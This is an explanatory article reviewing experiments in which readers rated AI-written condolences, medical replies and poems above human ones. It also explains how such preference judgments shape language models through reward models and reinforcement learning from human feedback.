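# Preferences for AI-written empathy, poetry and advice, and whether AI should be trained to satisfy them

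## What it means to prefer a text, and how preferences train AI

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write condolences, poems and personal advice. In many experiments since 2023, readers have rated this writing above writing by people, including some doctors and trained writers. AI developers train their models on similar judgments, in which people compare two answers and say which they prefer. This training can therefore teach models to write in the ways that readers in the experiments prefer.

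*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes a typical experiment of this sort. The researchers gave 54 people ten short first-person accounts, half of happy events and half of painful ones. Each account came with two replies, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The readers didn't know which was which. The researchers had collected human replies from ten people and used only those from the five they judged most compassionate. Readers scored each reply for compassion, then picked the one that better addressed the account. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.50 for the human replies, and readers also picked GPT-4's more often.

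A reader who compares replies to someone's painful account may later learn that GPT-4 wrote the one she preferred. She may not care, she may decide that the reply was glib after all, or she may still think it was the better reply but want to hear from a person next time. All three reactions make sense, and together they show that the word "preference" covers several different things.

### Liking, choosing and judging better

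Liking a reply means enjoying it or taking comfort from it. Judging it better means thinking it does its job better by some standard, which a reader can do without feeling anything, as a teacher does when marking essays. Choosing it means picking it over something else. A choice may follow from liking or judgment, but also from habit, cost or a wish for human company.

Economists have long inferred what people prefer from what they choose, because choices are visible. They call the result a revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how AI research adopted this method, along with the assumption that a single number can represent how much a person prefers each option. The method is convenient, but it doesn't show which motive produced a choice.

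Experimenters mainly measure preferences by asking people to rate texts on a scale, pick between two texts shown side by side, or choose a source before reading anything. Each method can measure more than one sense of "preference". A rating question can ask how much people like a text or how good they think it is, and people asked which text is better may instead say which one they like.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) separates liking a reply, judging it better and choosing it more clearly than most studies do. Some of its rating questions were about the reply ("The response was empathetic") and others were about the reader ("Reading this response makes me feel comforted"). In one experiment, 196 students imagined themselves in painful situations and read replies from either undergraduate research assistants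 or GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They rated GPT-4o's replies about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale for both sets of questions, so they liked the AI replies more and also judged them better. But before each reply they had chosen between a deck marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and they picked the human deck 57.8% of the time. That figure was between 57% and 62% in all four experiments.

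That comparison is limited because students rated only replies from the source they had just picked. The AI ratings therefore come from moments when a student was willing to hear from an AI, and no student rated both replies to the same situation.

The same reader could give three different verdicts on a pair of texts, depending on how her preference is measured. In an invented example, she reads two replies to a situation that Wenger and colleagues used, in which you set out to finally tell your father how much you care and find that he has died in his sleep. A person replies in two clumsy sentences that she lost her own father and is sorry. An AI system replies with a careful paragraph about the things left unsaid. When the reader scores the replies an hour apart, she gives each a 4 out of 5. When she sees them side by side, she notices that only the AI paragraph mentions the unsaid words,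 and picks it. If asked beforehand whom she wanted to hear from, she would have said a person. The results are a tie, a win for the AI and a win for the human, although she has not changed her mind.

Real data show a gap like the one between her first two answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators (people who judge AI answers for researchers or developers) score single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, pick the better answer in a pair or call the two equal. They then used the scores to pick a winner in each pair, so that a 5 beat a 4, and compared the results with the annotators' direct choices. In 500 comparisons by people, the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time.

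That figure overstates the conflict, because in most of the mismatches one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Outright reversals made up about 14% of the comparisons. People also disagree with each other under a single method. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's paired verdicts with the majority of three others, they found 62.7% agreement, with half credit where only one side called a tie. Still, the two methods matched in only about 41% of cases, compared with about 33% expected by chance. In one of their examples, annotators who saw two answers side by side favoured the denser one and found the other dull, but the dense answer lost marks for its density when it was scored alone.

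A choice between two texts also doesn't record how strongly the person preferred the winner, or why, as *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. The data looks the same whether a reader picked a reply because it showed an understanding of the problem or because it was longer.

### How to read the numbers

Studies use different scales, so researchers who want to pool them convert each result into a standardised difference (such as Cohen's d, Hedges' g or SMD), which is the gap between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 studies in which raters compared the empathy of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with that of health professionals. The pooled difference was 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT, which the paper translates as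 roughly two points on a ten-point scale, implying a typical spread of about 2.3 points. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of ChatGPT would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a health professional about 73% of the time. Results differed a great deal between studies, so 0.87 is a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

The size of d depends on what the gap between ratings is divided by. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report a d of 0.73 for their first experiment, but dividing the 0.58-point gap by the ordinary spread of the scores (between 0.5 and 0.6) gives about 1.0. Both figures are correct, because every reader rated both kinds of reply and the 0.73 comes from dividing the gap by how much it varied from reader to reader. A d from a study where the same people rated everything therefore isn't directly comparable to a d from a study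 that compared separate groups.

Researchers often convert the percentages from paired comparisons into odds. In their third experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared GPT-4's replies with those of trained crisis-line volunteers. Readers who didn't know who wrote each reply picked GPT-4's 74% of the time, so the odds were 74 to 26, or about 2.8 to 1. Readers who were told who wrote each reply picked GPT-4's 62% of the time, which is odds of about 1.6 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that naming the authors made no difference.

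Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared short literary passages by graduate writing students with passages by versions of GPT-4o that they had further trained, each on a single author's books. When judging writing quality, lay readers, who had no training in the craft, picked the AI passage about 70% of the time, a clear majority. The paper reports this result as an odds ratio of 5.42, which is the odds of picking the AI passage divided by the odds of picking the human one. Because those odds are reciprocals, the ratio is the square of the plain odds, which are about 2.3 to one. Mistaking 5.42 for the plain odds would put the AI's share at 84%.

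### What blind and labelled tests hold fixed

In a blind comparison, the experimenter doesn't tell readers who or what wrote each text. Readers may guess, but they have only the words to judge by, so a consistent preference must come from something in the texts. It could reflect compassion or skill, but it could also reflect differences in length, polish or the time the writers had, because blinding doesn't control for these.

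To isolate the effect of knowing the author, an experimenter keeps the words the same and changes only the label saying whether a human or an AI wrote them. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 2025) reports nine such studies with more than 6,000 people, who found the same AI-written replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had sent them. The penalty for an AI label can be modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found advice labelled as human more empathic than advice labelled as AI, by a standardised difference of 0.27.

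That 0.27 and the 0.87 from Howcroft and colleagues come from different texts, readers and questions, so their ratio is weak evidence that good writing outweighs the label three to one. The crisis-line experiment is a better guide, because both groups received replies from the same pool and the labels were true. In that experiment, the label cut GPT-4's lead roughly in half, from 24 points above an even split to 12. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) also studied both texts and labels, for relationship advice, in two experiments with a total of 1,141 people. Readers rated the advice from language models higher for overall quality, understanding of the person's situation and the wish to help.

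Studies with truthful labels come closest to ordinary life, where people usually know whether they are writing to a chatbot or a friend. But these studies mix the effect of the words with the effect of knowing who wrote them, so researchers also need the other designs. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review of the field, reports that people rate AI wording higher but give lower ratings when they believe an AI is the author. It also finds it puzzling that people still tend to prefer empathy from humans.

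Much of this work is limited by its reliance on observers. None of the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' studies had asked the medical question or had to live with the answer. They could judge whether a reply sounded kind, but only the patient could say whether it helped.

### How comparisons become behaviour

A developer starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and on examples of good answers. The developer has the model write several answers to the same request and asks people to compare them. These comparisons, along with ratings and other reactions used in training, are called human feedback.

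Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and a model in training produces far more answers than anyone could read. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Given a request and an answer, it produces a score. The reward model gets no separate definition of kindness or truth. If annotators tend to pick replies that name the other person's feelings, such replies will score higher, even if no annotator could have explained the choice.

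The developer then uses the score to change what users see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this arguably the most common approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A simpler method leaves the original model unchanged. The model writes many answers to each request, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

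Bansal and colleagues tried the simpler method with Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023, drawing 64 answers to each request. They built one reward model from ratings and another from paired verdicts, then had people compare the winning answers with those of an older OpenAI model. An answer drawn at random from Alpaca won 33.9% of the time. Selection by the ratings-based reward model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the one built from paired verdicts raised it to 45.1%. But when people scored the answers one at a time, the two reward models did about equally well, with gains of 5 and 4 points. A good part of the apparent advantage came from testing the system with the same kind of question that had trained it. (GPT-3.5 supplied the training feedback here, standing in for people to save money, so the experiment is evidence about the route from feedback to behaviour and much less about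 human taste.)

Annotators who produce training data usually compare two AI answers, whereas experiments with consoling replies compare an AI's reply with a person's. Still, if readers in the experiments reliably prefer a warm opening or a tidy restatement of the problem, annotators with similar tastes will probably prefer it too, and training will then make the AI use it more often with everyone.

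An AI system's alignment target is whatever its developer trains it to satisfy or conform to. Training on human feedback makes people's preferences the target in practice, often without anyone deciding that they should be.

Whether they do depends partly on what people are responding to when they prefer a text. Readers of GPT-4's consoling replies may have recognised understanding, or they may have responded to length and fluent warmth that would fit any sad story. It also matters whether the preference lasts. The experiments above lasted one or two sittings, but people use chatbots for months, and Tomašev and colleagues stress that values change over time and that an AI assistant can help to change them. The hardest question is whether preferences should decide what AI is trained to do. Even a lasting preference that tracks something real may be the wrong thing to train for, if the answer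 people like best is not the one that serves them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding AI systems to standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and a reply that people prefer in every comparison can still fail to meet those standards.

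## Empathy: how AI replies win higher ratings

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, ran the earliest of the clinical comparisons that Howcroft and colleagues later reviewed. They took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. Each question already had a reply from a doctor whose credentials the forum's moderators had checked. They also put the questions to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and had three health professionals judge each pair of replies blind. The judges preferred ChatGPT's reply 78.6% of the time. On a five-point empathy scale, they gave ChatGPT an average of 3.65 and the doctors 2.15.

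One person on the forum had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye, and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT began by saying sorry, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, listed the symptoms that would need urgent care, and ended by saying that blindness was unlikely. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's reply. It's hard to say why, because it was warmer than the doctor's but also longer and more thorough.

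An empathy rating in these studies measures how much understanding and care a reply conveys to a reader, whatever the writer thought or felt. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that chatbots can't be more empathetic than clinicians because they aren't empathetic at all. That may well be true, but it doesn't change how empathetic their replies seem to readers, which is what the studies compared.

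### How large the lead is

Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies that compared chatbots with health professionals on real patients' questions. At least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them, and dermatologists scored higher in the other two. The pooled difference was 0.87 in the chatbots' favor (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The difference was 1.03 for GPT-4 across nine studies and 0.51 for GPT-3.5 across four. The GPT-3.5 interval includes zero, and the gap between the two models could be due to chance.

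Individual studies' results vary widely around that average. GPT-4 led hospital staff by 2.08 in answering patients' complaints, while dermatologists led GPT-3.5 by 0.99. The review estimates that 97% of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Measurement was also rough. Fourteen of the 15 studies used home-made measures, often a single question. The other study used an established ten-question scale to compare GPT-3.5 with neurologists, and GPT-3.5 led by only 0.15. One study can't show that better measurement shrinks the effect, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 0.87 average.

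Outside medicine the average is lower. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which accompanies the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, pools 19 effects, all of which favour AI. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the pooled estimate as 0.54. Under the bell-curve assumption used to convert 0.87 to 73%, this means that a random rating of an AI reply would beat a random rating of a human one about 65% of the time.

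Most of these studies tested models that are now several generations old. *HEART* (2026) covers 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers took 300 conversations in which someone was looking for emotional support, and had both people and models write the supporter's next message. Readers who didn't know the authors chose the model's message in 46.8% of human–model comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Those figures average strong models with weak ones. In the benchmark's overall ranking, to which AI judges contributed, GPT-5 came first, while the best human beat GPT-4o and the Gemini 3 preview. (Hippocratic AI, a company with its own healthcare model, took part in the research, and its model came second.)

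### Crisis volunteers against GPT-4

Doctors on a forum are a weak test of human empathy because they aren't there mainly to console people. Ovsyannikova and colleagues looked for a stronger human comparison in four experiments with GPT-4. The second used the same ordinary writers as the first, described above, but recruited 197 new readers and told half of them who wrote each reply. Readers picked GPT-4's reply 68% of the time when they didn't know who wrote it and 57% when they did.

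For the third experiment, the researchers recruited five trained volunteers from a crisis line in Toronto. The 247 readers gave GPT-4's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. In the fourth experiment, 58 readers saw replies from the same two sources, all truthfully labelled by source, and rated how understanding, validating and caring each one was. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, with the largest gap on caring (3.24 against 2.69). These scores partly explained its lead in compassion.

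In every experiment, GPT-4's advantage was larger for painful events than for happy ones. In the first, it led by 0.85 points on painful events and 0.32 on happy ones. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that people associate compassion with suffering and may care more about who shares in their good news.

The crisis volunteers are a better comparison than the forum doctors, but "expert" overstates their experience with this task. They had trained to help people by telephone, and the experiment had them write a single reply to a stranger's account. Their replies scored no higher for compassion than those of the selected ordinary writers, and readers showed no preference between the two groups. Either their training adds little to empathy or, more plausibly, much of what it adds doesn't show in one written message. Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, said in the University of Toronto's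 *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* that chatbots may deliver useful surface-level compassion without the deeper care that gets to the root of a mental health disorder.

### The template

Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the wording of replies as well as their ratings. They collected 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support and hired 27 writers with psychology or related degrees to answer them as a close friend would. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 answered the same posts. Readers again preferred the models' replies, rating them between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the human writers' replies.

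The researchers then broke the replies down into ten "tactics", things a writer does to express empathy:

| Tactic | What the writer does | Letter in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | Voices their own reaction, such as sorrow or delight | X |
| Paraphrasing | Restates what the person said or seems to feel | P |
| Validation | Says that the person's feelings are normal or justified | V |
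| Empowerment | Praises the person's character or ability to cope | E |
| Reappraisal | Offers another way of seeing the situation | R |
| Advice | Suggests something to do | A |
| Information | Gives facts or points to a resource | I |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience of their own | none |
| Assistance | Offers to help in person | none |
| Questioning | Asks to hear more | none |

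Three people labeled the same 100 replies phrase by phrase, assigning at most one tactic to each phrase and counting a tactic once if it continued across several phrases. Their agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them then labeled the remaining replies. With a letter for each tactic, each reply becomes a short string that is easy to compare with others.

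Take an invented case, in which someone writes that a colleague she trained has just got the promotion she wanted. A reply in the AI style, with its tactics marked, might go like this:

> I'm so sorry this happened (X). You taught her the job, then watched her get the one you'd been working towards (P). Anyone would feel hurt by that (V). You could ask your manager what decided it (A). Many employers give feedback to internal candidates (I). One decision doesn't undo what you've built there (R), and it takes skill to train a colleague so well (E). You might give yourself a quiet evening before you answer any work messages (A). Whatever you're feeling is valid (V).

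The string is XPVAIREAV. Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for a pattern that would fit as many such strings as possible, and wrote it as a regular expression, a notation programmers use to search text. Their template begins with `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. The caret marks the start of the reply, a question mark makes the item before it optional, square brackets mean "any of these", and a plus sign means "one or more". So the reply may begin with an expression of feeling, followed by one or more instances of paraphrasing or validation in any order. It may then include another expression of feeling or some encouragement, before one or more instances of advice, information or paraphrasing.

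The full template adds four more blocks, `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`, which alternate between comfort and practical help. A reply matches if it follows the whole template from the start, or if it stops early at the end of a block. The invented reply matches because its opening (XPVAI) is followed by comfort (RE), help (A) and comfort again (V), and then it ends.

A friend might have written instead: "Oh no. That happened to me at my last place and I sulked for a month. Do you even still want to work there? I'm around tonight if you fancy a drink." After "Oh no," this reply departs from the template, which has no place for the friend's own story, the question or the offer of company.

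The template matched 83% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 85% of Llama's and 90% of Qwen's, but only 40% of those by the psychology graduates. In the model replies that matched, it covered between 85% and 92% of the tactics. Because the researchers had built the template on these same replies, they tested it again on 1,000 new posts, with a language model doing the marking. It matched 69% of replies from GPT-4o, 83% from Llama 3.3 and 60% from Qwen3. It matched 6% of the human replies, which were the most popular Reddit comments of at least 100 words.

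The contrast is real, but two features of the test exaggerate it. First, the template leaves out three of the ten tactics, so a reply that opens with the writer's own story can't match it, and 68% of the Reddit comments contained some self-disclosure. Second, the test compares replies from a single model with comments from many people, who have different habits. One person answering 1,000 posts would probably become repetitive too. The repetition still matters for users, because millions of them get their replies from the same few models.

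The models and the psychology graduates used the tactics in nearly the same order of frequency, but the models used the common ones in almost every reply. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in all of its replies, gave advice in 96% and validated in 90%. The models rarely used the less common tactics. None of the three models in the first sample disclosed anything about itself, while 17% of the graduates' replies included some self-disclosure. Qwen asked a question in about 1% of replies, GPT-4 Turbo in 6% and Llama in 11%.

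It makes sense for a model not to talk about its past, since it would have to invent one. The lack of questions is harder to explain, because a chatbot can ask them and use the answers. But questions have little chance to help in these experiments, because a reader judging a single reply never sees the answer, and a reply that asks first and advises later looks unfinished. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), a follow-up to Ayers and colleagues' work, excluded replies that asked for further information because they implied that the conversation went on.

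Ruben and colleagues had coders who didn't know AI was involved score 65 of the original question-and-reply pairs for 13 features. ChatGPT's replies contained more validation, reassurance, praise for seeking help and signs of close listening than the doctors' did. Groups of such features accounted for 62% of the variation in empathy ratings among the doctors' replies and 22% among ChatGPT's, so readers were apparently responding to them in human writing as well.

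None of this proves that the template causes the high ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe what the models' replies have in common, but they didn't test whether scores fell when the template was removed. Readers may also form one overall impression that influences every rating they give. In Ruben and colleagues' data, ratings of trust, quality and liking all followed the same pattern as empathy. Ovsyannikova and colleagues likewise describe GPT-4's replies as drawing out more details from the person, which is hard to reconcile with Gueorguieva and colleagues' finding that models seldom asked questions.

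### Length, time and weak opponents

ChatGPT's replies to the forum questions averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. Quartz (2026) attributes the chatbot's advantage to this difference, and points out that the doctors had other patients to see. The judges' preference for ChatGPT did fall, from 78.6% to 71.4%, when Ayers and colleagues looked only at doctors' replies of above-median length, and it fell to 62.0% for the longest quarter. That quarter began at about 62 words, so the preference might have been smaller still if the replies had been equally long. Howcroft and colleagues' review includes a study of plastic surgery questions in which ChatGPT's full-length replies beat the clinicians' but its brief ones had no significant lead.

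But length can't be the whole explanation. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' experiment, the psychology graduates had plenty of room to write and averaged 234 words, while Llama averaged 147 and Qwen 166. Readers still rated both models' replies as more empathetic.

Length partly reflects how much time and effort the writer could give. Ruben and colleagues' coders found the largest difference in how rushed the replies seemed, with doctors scoring 2.42 on a three-point scale and ChatGPT 1.11. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) compares GPT-3.5 and an early 2024 version of Claude with health professionals recruited online, who were paid modestly and spent 8 to 15 minutes on nine replies. That left them less than two minutes each time to deliver bad news or calm someone down. Gueorguieva and colleagues' writers spent about five to twelve minutes on each reply.

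The table shows these comparisons. All scores are out of 5, but some studies measured empathy and others measured compassion.

| Study | AI model | Human writers | AI score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Volunteer doctors on a forum | 3.65 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| Ruben and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | A sample of the same replies, with lay readers | 3.25 | 2.60 | 0.65 |
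| *Empathy AI in healthcare* | GPT-3.5 and Claude | Health professionals writing quickly | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-4 | Best five of ten ordinary writers | 4.08 | 3.50 | 0.58 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, third experiment | GPT-4 | Crisis-line volunteers | 4.08 | 3.47 | 0.61 |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Psychology graduates | 4.18 | 3.71 | 0.47 |

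Hurried professionals scored about a point and a half lower than the AI. People the researchers had chosen for their kindness or training scored about half a point lower, even though they were compared with newer models. The gap shrank mostly because the human scores were higher. In the last four rows, the human score rises from 2.6 to as much as 3.71, while the AI score hardly changes.

In the second row, the gap shrank even though the writers were the same. Ayers and colleagues' judges were health professionals who were also co-authors of the paper, and they saw the two replies side by side. Ruben and colleagues' 1,454 lay readers each saw one reply, which was labeled, sometimes falsely, as written by a doctor or a chatbot. So a good part of the original gap may have come from who was judging and how, not only from the doctors' haste.

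Two other results suggest that professionals do better when the task is closer to their usual work. In only two of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review did clinicians answer their own patients with access to the medical records. Dermatologists scored higher than the AI in one, and in the other GPT-4 led by 0.48, about half the pooled figure for that model. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, published in August 2026, 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life treatment in intensive care. About 43% of the physicians' texts and 42% of the AI's scored at least 4 for empathy, compared with 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised. The study used invented scenarios at one hospital, but its result fits the view that AI wording and human judgment each contribute something different.

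Even allowing for all this, some of AI's advantage is real skill, since GPT-4 beat people who had training, time and a reason to try. Part of that skill is consistency. In Ayers and colleagues' study, 27% of the doctors' replies fell below "acceptable" for quality, compared with under 3% of ChatGPT's. A writer who is never curt or distracted can get the highest average rating without writing the best individual reply, which may be why the best human in *HEART* still outranked several strong models. Desmond Ong, who led the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, adds patience and constant availability. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong describes being able to text a chatbot at 2 a.m. and get a long reply. That is a real benefit, but a blind comparison of two texts measures only the replies themselves.

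### Why a winning reply may wear thin

Gueorguieva and colleagues think that readers won't notice the template the first few times but will after many exchanges. Suppose a woman whose father has died gets a dozen messages over the next week, all drafted with the same chatbot. Any one of them would probably beat a clumsy two-line note in a blind comparison, but by the fifth she can tell that the next sentence will say her grief is valid. The first time someone restated her loss so carefully, she took it as a sign that they had thought about her. Once every message does it, she can't tell which senders thought about her.

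Ratings also depend partly on what readers are used to. Ruben and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's phrases may have scored well because people rarely hear them from doctors. If AI drafts make validation common in messages to patients, or if doctors learn to write that way themselves, the phrases will stop standing out and the gap in ratings may close.

Replies that always follow the same structure also take less account of the situation. *HEART* includes 20 conversations in which the person seeking help was angry, sceptical or unwilling to accept it. The models tended to go on reassuring and solving problems, while people more often named the tension or set a boundary. The leading models had beaten the average person in ordinary conversations, but in these they only matched the average person. Twenty conversations is a small sample, but more soothing could clearly fail when someone has just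 said that they don't want to be soothed.

Repeated structure may not put people off. People have said "Sorry for your loss" for generations, and mourners don't usually hold it against them. The models also paraphrase the details of each person's story, so two replies with the same structure can still differ a good deal in content. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' readers saw GPT-4 answer ten accounts in a row and still preferred it overall, so any weariness wasn't enough to erase its lead in one sitting. Finding out whether readers tire of such replies over months would take a different kind of experiment.

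A developer who trains on paired comparisons would have trouble seeing whether people tire of templated replies, even if the problem were severe. Annotators judge each reply on a single occasion, and they aren't asked what it is like to receive the same template for the hundredth time.

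## Poetry and fiction: which readers prefer the AI text, and why

Poems and stories are harder to judge than replies to someone's bad news, which most readers can tell fairly quickly are helpful or not. Some poems and stories please at once, while others look like nonsense until a reader has reread them or read a good deal else. Literature also has many trained readers, so researchers can compare their preferences with everyone else's, and the two groups often disagree about AI writing.

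### ChatGPT against ten poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known poetry comparison in 2024, using ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. They took five poems by each of ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, the satirist Samuel Butler, Byron, Walt Whitman, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky. Every poem had fewer than 30 lines, and none was among its author's ten most popular on the website that supplied them. The researchers asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced, regardless of quality.

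In the first experiment, 1,634 people each saw ten poems for one poet, five real and five imitations by ChatGPT, and said whether a human or an AI had written each. They were right 46.6% of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing, and over 16,340 answers the shortfall is too large to be chance. Readers had noticed some difference but misinterpreted it, so they called the imitations human more often than the real poems. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year at most, and two-thirds weren't familiar with their poet at all. But the more experienced readers did no better, and the more confident ones did slightly worse.

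In the second experiment, another 696 people rated ten of the poems, one for each poet, with five by the poets themselves and five by ChatGPT. They scored each poem on seven-point scales for overall quality and 13 other qualities, including rhythm, imagery and beauty. The researchers told one group that human poets had written all the poems, told a second group that AI had, and didn't tell the third who had written them.

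ChatGPT's poems scored 1.05 points higher than the poets' for overall quality, a standardized difference of 0.67, although Porter and Machery had predicted that the real author would make no difference to the scores. The AI poems' biggest lead was for rhythm (0.85), and originality was the only quality on which they had no clear lead. The label also affected scores, with people who believed they were reading AI poems rating overall quality an average of 0.8 points lower than people who believed they were reading poems by human poets.

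Ten poems is a small sample, however many people rate them. Still, each of ChatGPT's five poems outscored all five human poems, a result with a 1 in 252 chance of occurring if authorship were unrelated to the scores. The choice of human poems is a more serious concern. One was Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", which few people would choose to interest a newcomer in poetry, since it satirizes a newspaper that closed long ago and refers to a seventeenth-century French moralist.

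The result also depends on the model. In a 2021 study by Köbis and Mossink, readers rated poems by GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3.5, below human ones, whether or not they knew which were AI-written. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the 2024 scores are weak evidence of how the latest models would do.

### Why an easy poem might win

Porter and Machery think people preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to follow. Each of the five ChatGPT poems in the second experiment has an obvious subject, such as sadness, the beauty of nature or a beautiful, unhappy woman. When readers in the first experiment explained their guesses, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's poems were also more likely to rhyme throughout (89%, against 40% of the human poems).

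This would also explain the backwards guesses. Readers expected to like human poems more, so when they liked a poem, they assumed a human had written it. The group who knew nothing about authorship also guessed who had written each poem, and ChatGPT's poems again passed as human more often than the human poems did. This difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how highly each reader had rated the poem.

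But "easy" can mean more than one thing. One of the Dickinson imitations borrows the opening of her poem about a bird that comes down a garden path. In Dickinson's first stanza, the bird bites a worm in half, and the last line is "And ate the fellow, raw". In ChatGPT's version, the bird hops along the grass while the speaker watches, and the stanza ends with "And felt the world amass."

Dickinson's line uses plain words and can be understood without notes. "Fellow" is a comically polite name for a worm that is being eaten. ChatGPT's line sounds solemn and rhymes neatly with "grass", but to amass is to gather or pile up, and nothing in the stanza is gathering. Read sentence by sentence, the real poem is clearer. The imitation is easy only for a reader who takes in a bird, a rhyme and a vague feeling of wonder without asking what it means.

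Raters in the second experiment had little reason to linger over the poems. Their fee and the stated hourly rate imply a session of about ten minutes, or roughly a minute to read and rate each poem.

### What Davis's criticism defeats

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024), a computer scientist, went through all 50 of ChatGPT's poems and picked out the line about the world amassing as one of the worst. Davis found that some of the better lines were copied from the poets themselves. One "Chaucer" poem was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, a "Dickinson" poem took its whole first stanza from Dickinson, and a "Byron" poem began with Byron's most famous line. In the rest, Davis found almost no interesting thoughts, metaphors or phrases.

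The range of forms was narrow too. Of the 49 poems other than the copied Chaucer, 47 have a regular alternating beat and 42 consist of four-line stanzas, nearly all with the simplest rhyme schemes. Only the Shakespeare imitations use the form of the poet they imitate. The Whitman imitations are in tidy rhyming verses, although Whitman is famous for long unrhymed lines.

Davis uses this sameness to dispute the title of Porter and Machery's paper, which calls AI poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry. Under Davis's rule, a poem counts as AI-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme in pairs or alternately. The rule correctly classifies about 88% of the poems of each kind. Davis devised it knowing which poems were AI-written, which usually inflates a rule's accuracy, but it also correctly classified about 85% of the 702 poems in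 an anthology of human verse. Davis expects that readers would have scored very well if they had first seen five labeled examples of each kind.

So the poems are easy to tell apart, but these readers didn't know what to look for. They found the poems "indistinguishable" more because they were new to this kind of verse than because the poems were alike. The result is still useful, since most people who come across an AI poem are also new to it.

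Davis accepts that people liked ChatGPT's poems more, thinks Porter and Machery explain why correctly, and even allows that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. But he rejects the inference that a poem is better because people rated it higher. He calls the superiority of a real Whitman poem over its imitation close to an objective truth, and suggests that measures of richness or depth would confirm it, though he doesn't measure either. His criticism refutes the headlines about ChatGPT outwriting Shakespeare, but not the more modest finding that people who seldom read poetry, given about a minute per poem, preferred the imitations.

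Davis qualifies that finding. The ten poets were mostly difficult and weren't writing for a mass audience, and he suspects that Longfellow, Kipling, Frost or Edna St. Vincent Millay would have done better. A blind test about a century earlier had included poems by two of those four.

### Unsigned poems in the 1920s

For *Practical Criticism*, Richards (1929) handed out unsigned poems at lectures, mainly in Cambridge, and collected written comments a week later. The book covers 13 poems and gives the rough percentage of comments on each that were favorable. The most popular poem, with 54%, was by J. D. C. Pellew, whom hardly anyone reads now. An army chaplain's sentimental verses about lost love got 53%, Millay 52% and Christina Rossetti 51%. Thomas Hardy and Gerard Manley Hopkins got 31% each, John Donne 30% and D. H. Lawrence 19%.

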